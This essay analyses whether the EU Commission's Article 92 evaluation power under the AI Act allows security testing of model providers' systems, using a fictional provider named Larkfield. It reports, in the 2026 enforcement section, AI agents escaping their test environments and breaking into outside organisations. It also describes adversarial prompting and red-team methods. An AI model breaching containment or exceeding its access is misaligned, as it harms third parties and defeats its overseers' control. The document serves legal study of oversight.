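# Security testing under the AI Act's power to evaluate models

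## The Commission's evaluation power and the kinds of security test at issue

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it covers products that use AI, such as medical devices or software that ranks job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make these models. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts.

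Companies that make the most capable models also have a legal duty to protect them against theft and attack. It is unclear whether the Commission may use Article 92 to check that protection. The Commission could read a company's security documents under other powers, but Article 92 does not expressly allow or forbid sending experts to examine the servers or try to break into them.

### Models, weights and the AI Office

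The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The full definition appears in *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the provision by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

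Some models fall into a higher class, those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Examples include risks to public health or public security. The Commission can itself put a model in this class. Its criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to its question-and-answer page.

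The AI Office, which supervises all of this, is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so both names in Article 92 refer to the same institution.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training the provider paid for. Theft is therefore a commercial problem, but it also makes the model harder to keep safe. A provider can monitor how customers use its model, block some requests and close accounts, but it cannot apply these controls to a stolen copy running on other machines, or recall that copy. The thief can also train the copy further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

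### The duty to protect the model

Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(d) requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Providers of less capable general-purpose models have no such duty under this article.

Article 55 does not specify how much protection is "adequate". Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, gives more detail. It lists accidental leakage of a model, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft as risks that the protection should take into account. It also calls for securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as cyber and physical access controls, and extends the protection, "if appropriate", to the whole life of the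 model. A recital gives the reasons for a law's articles, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that it is not strictly binding. Recital 115 can therefore help a court interpret "adequate", but it cannot create a duty that Article 55 lacks.

With that help, the scope of the duty is fairly clear. It covers the model as well as its physical infrastructure, so a provider that locks its server room but lets every employee download the weights has not protected the model. How much protection the duty requires is much less clear. Article 55 lets providers show that they comply by relying on a code of practice, currently the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then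 assesses.

Point (a) of the same paragraph requires the provider to evaluate its model, including by "adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider does this testing itself and tests the model's behaviour, though the exercise is easy to confuse with a security test.

### Article 92, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 92* has seven paragraphs in the consolidated AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The European Commission publishes this version on the AI Act Service Desk website.

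Paragraph 1 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Office may use this ground only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", so the Commission has to seek information first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, if the model is one with systemic risk. This ground does not require an earlier request for information. The paragraph mentions one trigger, a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Office. But the words "in particular" come before the alert, so the Office can act without one.

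Paragraph 2 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. They may come from the scientific panel or elsewhere, provided they meet the criteria in Article 68(2).

Any case for security testing depends on paragraph 3, which lets the Commission request access to the model for an evaluation "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Source code is the program text that engineers write. The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" leaves the methods open. The paragraph describes the object of the access more narrowly, as "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and does not mention networks, storage, staff or premises. The Act does not define "evaluation", although it defines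 most of the other important words in the article.

Under paragraph 4, a request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline for compliance and the fines for refusal. The Act does not require a simple request for information to give reasons.

Paragraph 5 obliges the provider to respond, but its wording is slightly odd. The first sentence requires the provider or its representative to supply "the information requested", and only the second, on the people who act for a company, mentions providing access. The first sentence repeats the equivalent rule in Article 91 almost word for word, so the drafters most likely copied that rule and adapted only part of it. A provider would gain little by arguing that it need not give access, because the Act separately makes failure to do so punishable by a fine.

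Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations. It did so in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which covers access, independent experts and the proceedings that can end in fines.

Under paragraph 7, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access. The dialogue can cover the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its "other internal procedures and measures" to reduce them. Security controls easily fit that description, so the Office could learn a good deal about a provider's security if the provider is frank.

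### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Among other things, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Its list of amendments goes from Article 77 to Article 95, leaving Article 92 unchanged. Articles 55 and 101 also kept their wording.

The Omnibus did add a related power to inspect some AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. An AI system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. For those systems, the new Article 75a allows "all necessary remote or on-site inspections". Officials may enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms for the duration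 of the inspection.

Article 92 contains no comparable inspection power. Parliament and the Council set out a full one for AI systems but, in the same law, left the power over models unchanged. A provider will certainly cite that contrast against a wide reading of Article 92. It is a good argument against a power to enter buildings, but a weaker one against technical access, which Article 92 already grants explicitly.

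### From information requests to fines

Article 92 is one of four linked powers, and the Commission will usually begin with the mildest. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. For security, this could include a description of who can open the weight files, or the report of a test that the provider commissioned. An evaluation under Article 92 lets the Commission examine the model itself instead of relying on what the provider writes down.

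Measures come next. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
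- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item in Article 93's list omits Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. This makes an evaluation more important. Suppose the Commission believes that a provider guards its model weights badly and wants specific repairs. On the wording of Article 93, it cannot request steps to comply with Article 55. It can request mitigation, but only on the basis of an evaluation, or it can go as far as restricting the model. It can also make commitments binding if the provider is willing to offer them during a structured dialogue.

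Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum is EUR 300 million. The EUR 15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act's relevant provisions, failed to answer an information request or gave a misleading reply, failed to carry out a requested measure, or failed to give access to a model for an evaluation. Before it decides, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

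The Commission can therefore punish a breach of the cybersecurity duty without an evaluation, if it can prove the breach. Proving it is difficult, which is the practical reason to want a test. Article 101 is also poorly suited to getting a test started. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows with each day of refusal, but it only gives the Commission the power to fine. For AI systems, the Omnibus does provide for such daily payments, including against companies that refuse an inspection.

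### When the powers apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 92 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the other enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers therefore had a cybersecurity duty for a year before the Commission could enforce it. The detailed rules on evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

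Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer, but accounts of this rule differ in a way that could matter. The European Commission states in its answers to common questions that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. An annotated version of the transitional provision, *Article 111*, presents the same date as the deadline for their providers to take the necessary steps to comply.

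If the Act as a whole does not yet apply to an older model, the Commission cannot evaluate that model before August 2027. If only the provider's duties are deferred, an evaluation of compliance would make little sense, but the Commission could still investigate systemic risks, because that ground does not require a breach. The binding text, Article 111(3), refers to providers taking steps, which fits the second reading somewhat better. The delay does not cover models released since August 2025.

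### Five kinds of test

"Security testing" covers activities that range widely in intrusiveness, from typing questions into a chatbot to a months-long simulated break-in. The table describes five of them by what the tester does, what the tester accesses and what help the provider must give.

| Test | What the tester does | What the tester touches | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
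| Adversarial prompting | Writes inputs meant to make the model break its rules, for example by giving instructions for a weapon | The model, through its normal interface or a special one | An account, often with usage limits or filters switched off |
| Configuration review | Reads settings and compares them with good practice: who can open which files, what the company encrypts, what it logs | Exported settings, policies and read-only views of the systems | Documents, a read-only account and staff who can explain them |
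| Vulnerability scan | Runs software that looks for known flaws, such as outdated programs or services open to the internet | Live systems, through automated probes that stop short of breaking in | A list of addresses, permission and sometimes a login |
| Penetration test | Exploits flaws to get in, and combines small ones to get further | Live systems and possibly the data on them, within agreed limits | Written authorisation, a list of permitted targets and a contact who can stop the test |
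| Red-team exercise | Pursues a set goal, such as copying the weights, by the means a real attacker might use, deceiving staff included | Systems, people and sometimes buildings, over weeks or months | Authorisation from a few senior managers, who keep it secret from most of the defenders |

The term "red-teaming" has several meanings. AI developers often use it for adversarial prompting, and recital 13 of the Omnibus uses it for checks on whether an AI system complies with a ban on certain images. Security professionals use it for the simulated attack in the last row. A statement that the Commission may "red-team" a model therefore does not by itself mean that the Commission may attack a company's network.

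Adversarial prompting tests the model, while the other four activities test the company's systems. If the same weights were copied to another company's servers and each test were repeated, the prompts would produce much the same answers, because the answers come mostly from the weights. The results of the configuration review, the scan, the penetration test and the red-team exercise would all change, because they depend on the new company's passwords, software, staff and physical security.

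The line is not perfectly sharp. Many providers put filters between the user and the model, and a tester may get past a filter with a clever prompt without learning much about the weights behind it. The legal term "cybersecurity" also covers both sides of the line. Recital 115 lists the circumvention of safety measures alongside theft. Nolte and colleagues, who mainly study the separate cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems, place both the theft of weights and the manipulation of a model's outputs under that rule. They find that prompts which bypass safety limits are closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, the Act's term for resistance to accidental faults. So the Commission could check a small part of a provider's cybersecurity by prompting its model, but it would learn almost nothing about whether an intruder could steal the weights. It would need one of the other tests for that.

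Those four kinds of test also raise different legal issues. A configuration review is close to a request for documents, though it lets the tester see more. A scan sends traffic to machines that customers may be using. A penetration test would ordinarily be a crime without permission, and if the provider rents the machines, its permission may not be enough because someone else owns them. A red-team exercise adds secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with the authority's duty to announce its request, give reasons and set a deadline.

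### A fictional provider

Larkfield, an invented Californian provider, illustrates these differences. It has one model on the EU market, which was released in March 2026 and is classed as having systemic risk. Larkfield serves European users from a data centre in Frankfurt, on machines rented from a cloud company. Those machines hold working copies of the weights. The master copy is on Larkfield's own servers in Oregon, in a separate store with its own accounts and encryption keys. That store also holds the weights of an unreleased, more capable successor that Larkfield's staff use only for research.

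Larkfield's American address does not exempt it from the Act. The European Commission explains that the rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. This determines who has the duties, but not what the Commission may do to a server in Oregon. Even the new inspection power for AI systems covers only premises in the Union.

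It is less clear that the Commission may evaluate the successor. As a research model not yet on the market, it seems to fall under the exception at the end of the definition, and so would not be a general-purpose AI model for the purposes of Article 92. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 itself contains no such words. Larkfield could also lose the benefit of the exception without a public launch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing on the market can include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. If Larkfield's engineers began to run their customer service on the successor, the exception might no longer apply. Until then, a tester who gets into the store reaches both a model that the Commission may evaluate and the successor, which it perhaps may not.

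Suppose a contractor left Larkfield in the spring and nobody closed the contractor's account. The account has a weak password and can still read every file in the Oregon store.

Adversarial prompting of the released model will never reveal this. A configuration review probably will, because a reviewer who compares the list of people with access against the staff register will see the account and ask who this person is. A vulnerability scan will probably miss it, because every program is up to date and an account with too many rights is not a software flaw. A penetration tester may guess the password, log in and take a screenshot of the weight files as proof, and will then have entered a system that also holds the successor. A red team would go further, and might place a large dummy file in the store, send it out of the building overnight and see whether anyone at Larkfield noticed.

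## Whether poor cybersecurity is a ground for an evaluation

Under Article 92(1), the Commission can evaluate a model only to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. Suppose a former Larkfield employee writes to the AI Office alleging that the company is careless about who can read its weight files. The Commission could probably justify an evaluation by either purpose, but the choice affects what it must do beforehand and what it can do with the results.

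### Doubts about compliance

The compliance ground is the more obvious fit. It lets the Commission assess whether a provider meets its "obligations under this Regulation". Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity, so a doubt about whether Larkfield protects its model adequately is a doubt about compliance. Unlike Article 93, Article 92 does not list the duties it covers, and a court would have little reason to add one.

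Larkfield could reply that evaluating a model cannot check compliance with every duty in the Act. For example, it would not show whether the model's provider has appointed a representative in the EU. The ground might therefore cover only duties that concern the model itself. Cybersecurity would still qualify, because the duty is to protect the model. The objection is stronger against tests of the surrounding servers, but that concerns what an evaluation may cover once the Commission has a ground for one.

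The Commission can use the compliance ground to check cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, because only their providers have the cybersecurity duty. If a small company leaves the weights of an ordinary general-purpose model on an open server, it does not breach Article 55, so the Commission cannot evaluate the model on that ground. The Commission also cannot use the ground of investigating systemic risks, because it has the same restriction. It would first have to classify the model as one with systemic risk, and the criteria for doing so concern capability and reach rather than security.

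### What makes information insufficient

The Commission may use the compliance ground only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", a term the Act does not define. The AI Office decides whether the information is insufficient. It must consult the Board but does not need the Board's agreement. A provider can later argue before the Court of Justice that its answers were sufficient.

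Documents that the Office receives outside Article 91 are not enough on their own to justify a compliance evaluation. Signatories of the Code of Practice, for example, must give the Office unredacted access to their safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even if the Office found the framework far too thin, it would still have to send a formal request before opening a compliance evaluation. This adds little work, since the Office can ask for the missing details in the same request.

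The information must also be insufficient to assess compliance. For example, a hundred pages on encryption are insufficient if the doubt is about former contractors' accounts.

A reply may even contain too much information to justify an evaluation. Suppose Larkfield sends an internal audit that lists the contractor's account as still open. If that is enough to establish a breach, the Commission does not need to evaluate for compliance and, on the Act's wording, has no right to do so. It could start proceedings for a fine. But it might prefer to have the account closed, and Article 93 makes an evaluation a condition for requesting mitigation. To evaluate, the Commission would have to rely on the systemic-risk ground, or argue that one forgotten account raises doubts about the rest of the store that the audit does not resolve.

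An evaluation is easiest to justify when the provider refuses outright to answer. Larkfield could argue that the Act already punishes silence with a fine, but nothing in the Act makes the Commission choose between a fine and an evaluation. It could also argue that the Commission has "gathered" nothing that could be insufficient. That argument is weak too, because it would give the providers with the most to hide a simple way to avoid an evaluation. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, after which the company risks a fine. A careful official would probably wait until the second request also went unanswered before starting an evaluation.

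Whether a vague answer is insufficient depends largely on how specific the question was. If the Office asks Larkfield to "describe its access controls", Larkfield can reply that it restricts access in line with industry practice and fairly claim to have answered. The same reply is plainly insufficient if the Office asks who can read the weight files, when each person last did so, and how Larkfield revokes access for people who leave. Article 92 does not require a follow-up question, but the Commission would have a stronger case if it had asked one.

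The hard case is a complete and specific answer that officials in Brussels cannot check. Larkfield sends its policy, which requires managers to close each contractor's account on the last day of work. It also sends a statement that managers follow the policy, which the head of security believes but which is false.

One view is that a company's information about itself is always insufficient, because it shows only what the company believes. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, makes the related argument that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

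This is sensible as a policy but goes too far as a reading of Article 92. No document can be verified from its own contents. If that alone made information insufficient, every reply would be insufficient, and the condition would never rule out an evaluation.

A narrower reading would make the condition a real limit by requiring the Commission to identify something specific that the documents leave open. The former employee's letter would be enough, because it contradicts the policy. So would a recent break-in, access logs that do not match the policy, or a penetration test that left out the Oregon store. A general wish to double-check the documents would not be enough. This reading is an inference from the structure of the article, and the Commission may well take a broader view of its power.

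### Whether weight theft is a systemic risk

The systemic-risk ground has no insufficiency condition, so the Commission could rely on the former employee's letter without first sending Larkfield any questions. It would still have to connect weak security to a systemic risk.

Theft of a model's weights is better described as a source of systemic risk than as a systemic risk itself. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the weights of any model can be stolen, and the theft of a weak model harms only its owner. The danger to the public comes from what a thief can do with a powerful model outside the provider's control.

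The Act and the Code both support that description. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources". Recital 115 connects cybersecurity with "systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks", and mentions model theft in the same sentence. Under the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, signatories consult one appendix for sources of risk and another for the risks themselves. The list of sources includes weak infrastructure security and a model's vulnerability to exfiltration, which means being copied out of the provider's systems. The list of risks covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not theft.

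It is hard to see how anyone could investigate a systemic risk without examining its sources, although Larkfield's lawyers would notice that Article 92(1)(b) mentions only the risks themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 4% chance each year that someone steals Larkfield's weights, and a 10% chance that the thief then uses them for a serious attack in the EU. The annual risk from theft is 0.4%. If Larkfield secures its storage and cuts the chance of theft to 1%, the risk falls to 0.1%. An investigator who studied only the model's answers would miss that difference, because the model is as capable as before.

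A better objection is that this reasoning makes the systemic-risk ground too easy to use. Almost any security flaw slightly raises the chance of theft. If every flaw were enough, the Commission could call any security inquiry a systemic-risk investigation and skip the information request that the compliance ground requires. The insufficiency condition would still limit evaluations concerning copyright and documentation, but not those concerning security.

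A court could prevent this by requiring the Commission to explain each step from the flaw to the harm, including what the released model can do, why a thief would want it and how the harm could reach the EU at scale. The Commission would not have to show that the server is in Europe, because someone who steals weights in Oregon can use them against a hospital in Lyon. But its case would be weak if anyone could already download an equally capable model, since the thief would gain little. The Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available.

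An alert from the scientific panel would strengthen the case. Article 90(1)(a) lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. Without an alert, much depends on the reasons that the Commission states in its request for access. The Commission would have a weak reason if it had heard only that security is poor, and a much better one if it had heard that former staff can still copy a model that is good at finding software flaws.

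The Commission could also rely on both grounds at once. The compliance ground leads most directly to a finding that Larkfield breached Article 55. The systemic-risk ground avoids the insufficiency condition and leads to the kind of finding that Article 93 requires for mitigation.

### The Code as a benchmark and a defence

On either ground, someone has to decide how good Larkfield's security should have been. The word "adequate" in Article 55 gives little guidance on this, but the Code gives more. Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter covers security. The commitment before it covers safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

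Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a security goal, which specifies the attackers that its protection should withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The signatory must also consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. Under Measure 6.2 it must then put suitable protections in place, including those in Appendix 4. Among other things, the appendix recommends:

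- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- strict limits on who can reach them, and encryption of stored copies;
- checks on staff, and safeguards against a model copying itself out;
- outside security reviews, and red-team exercises against networks and buildings.

A signatory may replace a recommended measure with another that achieves the same objective. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the controls must stay in place until the provider publicly releases or decommissions the model. Release here means making the weights available for download, so selling access to a chatbot does not end the commitment.

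An evaluator can measure a provider's security against these commitments. Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and its security goal names former staff as a threat. The evaluator then only needs to determine whether Larkfield's controls would stop former staff, as the company promised, not what "adequate" means for the whole industry. The contractor's account shows that the controls would not stop them.

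The benchmark has a weakness, because the provider sets the goal. A company that aims only to keep out amateur hackers can easily meet its goal. The evaluator would then have to argue that the goal was too low for such a capable model, which returns to the vague question that the Code was supposed to make more precise. Missing a recommended measure is also not automatically a breach of the Act, since the Code is voluntary.

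The same commitments help providers defend themselves. If Larkfield hires a security firm, lets it attack the Oregon store and gives the Commission the full report with proof of the repairs, the Commission will struggle to call the information insufficient. A two-page summary would be much less persuasive, as would a test that covered only Frankfurt or one from February, before the contractor left. A signatory cannot easily claim to have thrown the report away, because the Code requires it to keep detailed records of its risk management for at least ten years.

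This gives providers a good reason to test their own security thoroughly and keep honest records. It also means the Commission is most likely to have a compliance ground against companies that test or share little, which may not be the companies with the worst security.

### The information requests of 2026

The Commission has already requested information from model providers, which is the step that the compliance ground requires. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

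Security was a large part of the exercise. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to make sure companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main issue was how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies that received requests. Some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

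These questions closely match the cybersecurity duty. They suggest that the Commission sees model theft as a matter of compliance with Article 55, and it can now judge the answers sufficient or insufficient. The questions do not show that the Commission believes it may test security itself, because it could ask all of them under Article 91 even if Article 92 did not exist.

The questions became more specific in the autumn, after two incidents in which AI models got out of their testing environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 9 October Virkkunen told a special meeting of the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said their first topic was security, including whether models run in environments that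 they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). dpa-AFX reported the same day that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but she did not name any company. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) connected the inquiry to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

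Article 92 has a similar condition, but it concerns information gathered under Article 91, and the companies had volunteered these documents. The Office's dissatisfaction with them justified a formal request. The Office would have to judge the replies to that request insufficient before it could open a compliance evaluation.

The Office sent both companies more questions in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) states that panel members contributed some of them. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Although a model breaching containment is different from an intruder stealing its weights, limits on network traffic, narrow account rights and alarms for unusual transfers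 help against both, so the Office could also learn a good deal from the replies about how well the companies protect their weights.

No public statement shows that an evaluation has followed. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. But in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The same article relays a report from unnamed sources that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission can open such proceedings without evaluating a model first.

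### The unreleased successor

Larkfield's unreleased model is harder to fit under either ground. As a research model, it seems to fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". If these exclusions apply in full, Larkfield has no duty under the Act to protect the unreleased model and the Commission cannot evaluate it, even though the newest model is often the one most worth stealing.

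The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have made this a practical dispute. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the exclusion puts testing outside the Act's scope. But The Next Web reports that unnamed sources told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act gives some support to that view. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the conditions for the higher class, which can happen during training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the Code also promise to assess risks at set points during development and to confirm their framework at least two weeks before launch. These early duties suggest that what happens before release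 matters.

But these duties can coexist with the exclusions. A provider that intends to sell a model may have to prepare during development, while the Commission waits until release to check whether it did. The Commission could then review how the provider developed the model, but it would gain no access before release. Article 92 also uses the defined term "general-purpose AI model", so the exclusion in the definition limits the power directly, and a voluntary promise under the Code cannot change that. The exclusion probably prevails for a model that a company actually uses only for research.

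The exclusion in Article 2(8) has less force if a provider tests a model that is already on the market, because the words "prior to" no longer fit. Some tests of unreleased models may also fall outside the exclusion, because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act uses that phrase for trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of a model accidentally escaping from a closed test.

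The Commission can avoid most of this argument at Larkfield. The Oregon store also holds the master copy of the released model, and anyone who can read the whole store can steal that copy. The doubt about former staff therefore concerns how Larkfield protects a model that the Act certainly covers, and it is still a ground for an evaluation even though the successor is on the same servers. If Larkfield moved the successor to a separate store with separate accounts, a doubt about that store alone would probably not justify an evaluation. The Commission would then have to wait until Larkfield released the successor or began to rely on it in its business.

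## Whether access to a model includes the systems that store its weights

Even when the Commission has a ground for an evaluation, it can find a contractor's forgotten account on a server in Oregon only if it can examine that server. Article 92(3) covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", while the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) extends to physical infrastructure. A provider therefore has to secure things that Article 92(3) does not expressly let the Commission examine.

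The Commission addressed part of this gap in July 2026 with an implementing regulation that lists infrastructure among the things a provider may have to give access to. This helps the case for security testing, but the regulation does not specify the purpose of that access. The Commission also cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the Act does not give it.

### What the Commission can ask for

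Under Article 2(1) of the implementing regulation, the Commission requests access by adopting an access decision, which sets out what access the provider must give, how and by when. The decision must specify "the technical means, tools, components, and conditions". It can also include minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must answer and how many requests it must handle.

Article 2(2) gives examples of the access that the European Commission may request:

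- access through APIs, and "internal access";
- the source code and the model weights;
- "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model";
- the state of the system while someone interacts with the model, which the Commission may ask to inspect and modify.

A request may also cover every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and may go further. Larkfield's employees include the administrators of the Oregon store, who can see every account and what each one can open. The provider must also ensure that no technical "or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

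The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission cannot demand the whole list by default. Article 2(4) requires the provider to give the Commission access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are necessary for the objectives in Article 92(1), which are the two grounds for an evaluation.

### From the March draft to the July text

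The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted the main provisions on access, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarised the others. The table compares the draft with the text the Commission adopted on 20 July.

| Point | March draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
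| Contents of an access decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Also tools and the time limit |
| Limit on the access requested | None stated | "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Source code and weights | On the list | On the list |
| Hosting infrastructure | On the list | On the list, with no change of substance |
| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" | The same levels, with the words "but is not limited to" |
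| Provider's records of the Commission's access | The Commission may have logging disabled and removed | The Commission may have logging disabled |
| Speed of compliance | In a timely and effective manner | Without undue delay and within the time limit |

The most useful change for providers is the requirement that access be appropriate. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) had pointed out that the draft set "no explicit upper bound" on access. Actuaries rely on these models in insurance and pensions. The association supported the regulation's aims but suggested limiting access to what is necessary and proportionate. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, made the same request, according to PPC Land. So did BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

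The Commission chose the milder word "appropriate", although "necessary" appears in Article 2(4). The difference may not matter much in court, because EU institutions must act proportionately whether or not a regulation repeats the rule.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), for Article 2 to reflect what the Act requires of an access request. The final Article 2 mentions only the deadline, which also gives providers a little more certainty about timing. Requests must still state their legal basis, purpose and reasons because the Act requires it.

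The Commission rejected most of what the industry wanted. BSA asked it to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list, to hold a structured dialogue before every access decision, and to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls. CCIA Europe wanted APIs to be the preferred method and model access to be a last resort. Article 2 includes none of these changes. The industry ended up worse off on employee-level access. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft "seems to imply" an open-ended list, and the final text confirms that the list is open-ended.

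The Commission kept the infrastructure clause after BSA had warned that it might reach other companies' machines, so it probably wanted to avoid limiting its options. But this does not show that it had security tests in mind. BSA and CCIA Europe objected to almost everything else in the article, yet neither suggested that officials might use infrastructure access to test a provider's own defences. They seem to have understood this access as a way to get at the model.

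### A way to reach the model, or something to examine

An evaluator could want access to a server for two quite different reasons.

Suppose the Commission suspects that Larkfield's released model is hiding its skill at writing malicious software. Tests through an API may not settle this, because Larkfield filters what passes between the evaluator and the model, and the evaluator sees only finished answers. On the Frankfurt servers, the evaluator could run the model without the filters, record its internal calculations and confirm that it is the same model that customers use. The evaluator would be using the servers to examine the model, not to check who else can log in to them.

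If the Commission suspects that former staff can copy a model's weights, the evaluator needs to examine the servers that store them. This requires seeing accounts, encryption keys and network rules, and the evaluator may never run the model.

Read narrowly, the implementing regulation lets the Commission request access to infrastructure only as a means of examining the model. A security test of Larkfield's storage would need the wide reading, under which the Commission may also examine the infrastructure itself.

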